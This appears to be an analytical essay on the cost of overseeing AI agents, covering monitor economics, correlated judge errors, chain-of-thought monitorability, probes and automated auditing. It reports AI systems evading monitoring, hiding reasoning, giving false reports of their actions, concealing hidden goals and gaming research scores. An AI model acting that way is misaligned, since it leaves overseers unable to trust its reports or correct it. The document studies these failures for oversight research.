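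Sarbanes-Oxley sharply raised audit fees as a share of revenue, but it set requirements for each company, so revenue could then grow faster than fees. If the law had required a check of every transaction, the share would not have fallen unless the checks got cheaper. Companies covered by Section 404 also couldn't choose to drop the auditor's review of controls, the way Meta chose to drop its proactive scans for milder violations. When the amount of checking is voluntary, the share can fall as soon as managers decide to do less.

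## Whether automated monitoring stops the share from rising

An AI monitor runs on the same kind of computing as the system it checks, so when computing gets cheaper, the cost of both falls by the same factor. Test circuits built into chips get cheaper along with the chips in the same way. If software did all the checking, a 5% oversight share would stay at 5%. Probes that read a model's activations could lower the share, because they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

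The argument is sound for the checking that software does, but the work left for people can grow to make up most of the total, even if it starts as a tiny part.

### The work left for people

Suppose a job costs $1, with 95 cents for production and 5 cents for checking. Of the checking cost, 90% (4.5 cents) pays for computing and the other half a cent pays for people. Computing then gets ten times cheaper each year, while wages and the checks on each output stay the same. After one year, production costs 9.5 cents, automated checks cost 0.45 cents and people still cost half a cent, so checking makes up 9% of the total cost. After two years, production costs 0.95 cents and checking makes up 36% of the total.

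In general, if people account for a fraction φ of the starting oversight cost and computing has become *G* times cheaper, the ratio of oversight to production is

$$\frac{O}{P} = \frac{1}{19}\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi G\right]$$

| Who does the checking | Share at the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all of it | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
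| People do 10% | 5% | 9% | 36% | 84% |
| People do 1% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 37% |
| People do 10%, and their hours per output halve each year | 5% | 7% | 15% | 41% |
| Software does all of it | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Automating 90% of the checks delays the growth of the human part by the time it takes the price of computing to fall tenfold, and automating 99% delays it by twice as long. A tenfold fall takes about eleven months at Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly decline and four and a half years at Zhu's.

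Making the automated checks nearly free doesn't stop the share from rising. If probes cut their cost to zero at the start, the share would drop to 0.5%, then return to 5% after one year and reach 34% after two, following the path in the first row a year later. The automation is still worth having, since after two years the job costs 1.5 cents in total instead of almost 6.

The share holds steady only if human hours per output keep falling as fast as the price of computing. They could fall because agents make fewer mistakes or monitors raise fewer false alarms. They also fall as volume grows if the human work doesn't depend on volume. A team that labels 1,000 examples to calibrate a monitor does the same work whether the monitor then reads a million outputs or a billion.

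The approval requests that Fayyazi and colleagues counted give an idea of how much human work remains per task. If a model passes a quarter of them to a person, who spends two minutes on each at $50 an hour, human review costs between 0.6 and 21 cents per run. For the hypothetical agent that costs $1.30 per task, that is at most 14% of the combined cost of agent and reviewer. If the agent becomes ten times cheaper and the requests stay as frequent, the reviewer's share rises to at most 62%.

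### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A company could reduce the human work further by having a second model decide the cases that now go to people. This helps only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong, and Catalini and colleagues doubt that it would be. In an extension of their model, firms can replace an expert's check with an AI check whose price falls as computing grows. More tasks then look affordable to verify. But if the checker and the system it checks have the same blind spots, misalignment builds up unseen. The degree of alignment settles at

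$$\tau^{*} = \frac{T}{T + \eta\,\kappa\,\Delta}$$

where *T* is the time people spend on steering and verification, Δ is the measurability gap, η is how strongly the gap causes alignment to drift, and κ is a penalty for shared errors.

If *T* = 0.3 and ηΔ = 0.1, alignment settles at 75% without a penalty (κ = 1) and at 23% with κ = 10. If the AI checks also shrink the true gap to a tenth of its size, alignment returns to 75%. So AI checking does harm in this model only if the penalty outweighs the reduction in the gap. Catalini and colleagues assume that κ is much greater than 1 but don't measure it.

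Others have measured how often models err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined error rate varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. These are the results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for such judges.

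| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| The six above plus five small open judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

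The three leading models in the second row all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have made 7 errors in 400 instead of 27. A company that paid for all three would have cut its error rate only from about 8% to 7%. Adding more judges with the same correlation wouldn't help much, because *n*_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.8 here.

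The small models in the first row provide more independent evidence than the three leading ones, but they are wrong far more often. Mixing the two groups worked better on a second dataset, about the safety of responses. There, the mixed group's majority was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the majority of the three leading models. Adding small models, which cost little to run, therefore provides some independent evidence at low cost.

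Buying the second monitor from another company may not help. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer and found more agreement between models from the same developer. It also found more agreement between accurate models, which suggests that shared errors could become more common as models improve.

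Shared errors also limit what a cascade can save. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the cheap judge's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort, so combining the two kinds of judge gained little. Some of these apparent errors may be cases where the human raters disagreed. The comparison covers only two cheap judges, and Anthropic's cascade of classifiers worked well on a narrower task.

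These studies concern agreement among judges. The worry about AI oversight is that a monitor will miss the agent's mistakes, and the correlation between the monitor's errors and the agent's could be larger or smaller than the correlation among judges. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of the failures, which leaves one bad output in 1,000. If the monitor instead misses half of the failures because it shares the agent's blind spot, and catches 90% of the rest, about one bad output in 180 gets through at the same monitoring cost.

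Finding such blind spots takes human labels, but perhaps not many. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples per deployment to choose how to combine the judges' votes. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, those labels would cost about $420, however many outputs the judges then read. The method chose a plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets, so the practical value of the method is unproven. The labels would still show which judges fail together, as long as the labelled examples include the kinds of case those judges get wrong.

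### Keeping up with stronger agents

A monitor that costs a tenth as much as the agent is good value if it can follow what the agent is doing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rates both on the Elo scale used in chess. A 400-point gap means the stronger player is expected to score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores.

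The study covers chains in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one. Across a gap of 400 points in general ability, its calculated success rates for oversight are 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Splitting a large gap into small steps makes each step easier but adds steps that can fail. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works 51% of the time.

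The stronger side in these games is trying to win, whereas most of an agent's failures at work are honest mistakes, so the rates are a poor forecast for everyday monitoring. They are more relevant to agents that might work against their operators. The difference between 52% and 9% suggests that the type of task matters as much as the gap.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested the relation more directly, using 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor model can predict another model's behaviour from what that model writes. Larger monitors generally did better, and monitors that reason did better when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped most when the monitor could read the other model's chain of thought as well as its actions.

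If the monitor has to be as capable as the agent, the company can't save money by using an old, cheap model. In the earlier example, a monitor that reads each finished transcript once costs 8% as much as the agent if it runs at the agent's price, and 0.8% if it runs at a tenth of that price. The more expensive monitor raises the share but doesn't make it keep growing, because new monitors get cheaper along with new agents. The share grows if monitors need more computing to check each action as agents improve. If the monitor's computing relative to the agent's doubled every year, its cost would rise from 8% of the agent's to 64% in three years, even with no human labour.

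### Reasoning that is harder to read

Monitoring the chain of thought is good value because the agent has already written it, but it becomes worse value if the chain reveals less. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, did not seem to make its models' reasoning much harder to monitor. OpenAI based this on two training runs and warned that larger ones could be different.

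Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says that its concern about evasion comes largely from such tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

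Monitorability also decreased on the standard evaluations, according to the system card as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

This makes some encouraging figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or its reasoning may have revealed less. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but the flag count alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Either way, people have fewer alerts to review, and the share the company spends on monitoring falls.

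Monitoring has also become more extensive. OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. It also says auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

Using a different agent can make reasoning readable again. In its 2025 study, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computing this takes a "monitorability tax". Suppose the tax is 30%, so the $1.30 task costs $1.69, and reading the transcript costs 11 cents. The company would record the extra 39 cents as a production cost, and the oversight share would fall from 8% to 6%. If it counted the tax as oversight, since it paid it only to make monitoring easier, the share would be 28%.

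Probes might avoid that tax. Fayyazi and colleagues pressured agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, then tried to predict which agents would give a false report of what they had done. A probe that read the agents' internal activations scored a false report higher than an honest one 81% of the time, versus 65% for a monitor that read their reasoning (50% is guessing). Without that pressure, the probe and the monitor performed almost equally well. The researchers did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe, so its advantage may not last.

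More efficient model designs could instead raise the share. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, an efficient design in which the model runs the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its thinking without writing it down. They mainly feared the precedent, since other developers might extend the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. Such a design would lower the cost of producing an output and raise the cost of checking it, both of which would increase the required share.

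### Testing the monitors

Someone also has to measure how often a monitor is wrong, which requires cases where the right answer is known. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI systems with a harmless response to the same task, and tests 22 models as monitors. Most models that missed less misbehaviour also raised more false alarms, and open models missed more misbehaviour than proprietary ones.

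The labels were hardest to produce for "specification gaming", where a system appears to succeed at a task but defeats its purpose. Two experts had to review each example independently and agree on it. If each expert spent ten minutes on each of the 438 examples in this category, the work would take 146 hours and cost $14,600 at $100 an hour. This estimate excludes the candidates they rejected.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model on 153,581 examples to see whether this would make it a better monitor. It became better at detecting misbehaviour similar to the training examples, but not reliably better at detecting other kinds. People may therefore have to collect new examples whenever agents misbehave in new ways.

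By the 3/*p* rule, testers need about 300 known cases of one kind of misbehaviour, all caught by the monitor, to show that it misses fewer than 1% of such cases. For 20 kinds they need 6,000. At 20 minutes of expert time per case and $100 an hour, that takes 2,000 hours and costs $200,000. This is 20% of spending for a company that spends $1 million a year on its agents, but only 0.02% for one that spends $1 billion. The work grows with the number of kinds of failure rather than the number of outputs, so it can shrink as a share of spending even though people still do it.

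### Automated auditors and researchers

AI systems can also do some of the work of auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that investigates other models by chatting with them, analysing data and using tools that examine their internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that, in an exercise, a single agent discovered the hidden goal of a specially trained model 13% of the time. It often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

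If an audit finds only 42% of hidden goals, a clean report is weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and the audit never reports a goal that isn't there. After a clean report, the chance is still 6%. Repeating the audit would help less than the 42% rate suggests, because a goal that many agents have just missed is probably hard to find.

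Developers can measure how well such auditors work only by testing them on models whose hidden behaviours are already known, and people have to build those models. Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 such models, and says that basic questions about investigator agents remain open, including which tools are worth using. As with benchmarks for monitors, the human work is in creating test cases, which many later audits can reuse.

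Agents can also do research on making models safer. Most of this work counts as building the system, but the experiments give a good idea of how much checking is left when AI does most of a job. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do in seven days of work on the problem. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work. This cost $18,000, close to the $16,800 the two people would have cost at $150 an hour and eight hours a day.

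The agents' best method did less well outside the original experiment. It recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system. Some agents also gamed the score. On mathematics tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher that the experiment was about. Anthropic caught these cases and says that people still need to inspect both results and methods. It suggests that evaluating ideas, rather than finding them, could become the bottleneck in this research.

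In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader task. For each of ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write a short paper about it and train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

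The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults for which people had made proposals, after 6.4 hours on average. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Giving some agents a human idea to start from made no difference to how well they did.

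An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. A full run of five agents therefore cost at most $960, excluding training hardware, which is less than the $1,200 for a researcher's eight-hour day. If a researcher spends one day checking the winning method, human review is 56% of the combined cost of fees and wages. Reading all 1,601 of the agents' short papers at ten minutes each would take 267 hours and cost $40,000.

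Chen and colleagues left most of that reading to software. One monitor approved each method's code before it ran, another compared the code with the paper, and a third looked for cheating in the full record of each agent's work. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported.

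The true rate could be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so the checker may have shared the blind spots of the agents it checked. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

People still chose the faults, selected and validated the benchmarks, and set the rules that the monitors enforced. This work doesn't grow with the number of methods the agents try, so human hours per attempt can fall a lot for faults that people already know how to measure. Rare or unknown faults have no benchmark for the agents to work on. Some faults may also appear only after days of work, which would make each attempt much slower and more expensive.

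In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying out training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The scores are close given how little work was involved, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, which covers only the ten faults.

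### Proofs and test suites

Checking is most likely to be cheap when a program can verify the work without having to judge it. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification" and give mathematical proofs as an example, because you can confirm a proof is right without understanding how the AI found it. The program that checks proofs in Lean is small and well tested. It doesn't tend to miss the same errors as a language model, and its verdict doesn't depend on how capable the proof's author is, so the objections about correlated errors and capability gaps don't apply to it.

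Nobody has to read the proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right to a mathematician can express a different and easier claim. Someone also has to look at the definitions and assumptions, and decide whether the result is worth anything.

Even this remaining work can become the larger cost. If an expert needs an hour at $100 to check the statement behind GPT-6 Astra's $247 solution to an Erdős problem, the check makes up 29% of the combined cost. If proofs become ten times cheaper, the check makes up 80%. The share stays low only if people can reuse their work, as when they formalise a problem once and many models then attempt it.

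A test suite for software works in a similar way. Programmers write examples of what a program should do, and a machine checks the program against all of them after every change. If writing the suite takes 500 hours at $50 an hour and each run costs $1, testing costs $26 per change over 1,000 changes and $1.25 per change over 100,000. The human hours per change keep falling as the number of changes grows. This approach suits rewriting an existing program in another language especially well, because the old program's tests already describe most of what the new one should do.

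Tests are weaker evidence than proofs because they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A program can pass every test and still be insecure, slow or impossible to maintain. New features also need new tests, which an agent can write, but if it misunderstands the task, the same mistake may end up in both the program and the tests, and a person has to read the tests to find it.

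Most of what AI agents do in a business has no such specification. A program can check that an agent's payment matches the invoice, but not whether the company should have ordered the goods. Catalini and colleagues suggest extending machine checking to the record of the work, with signed logs that show which model acted, which tools it used and who gave permission. With such logs, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have spent less time on forged command results. A signature proves that an action took place and who authorised it, but a person or another model still has to judge whether the action was sensible.
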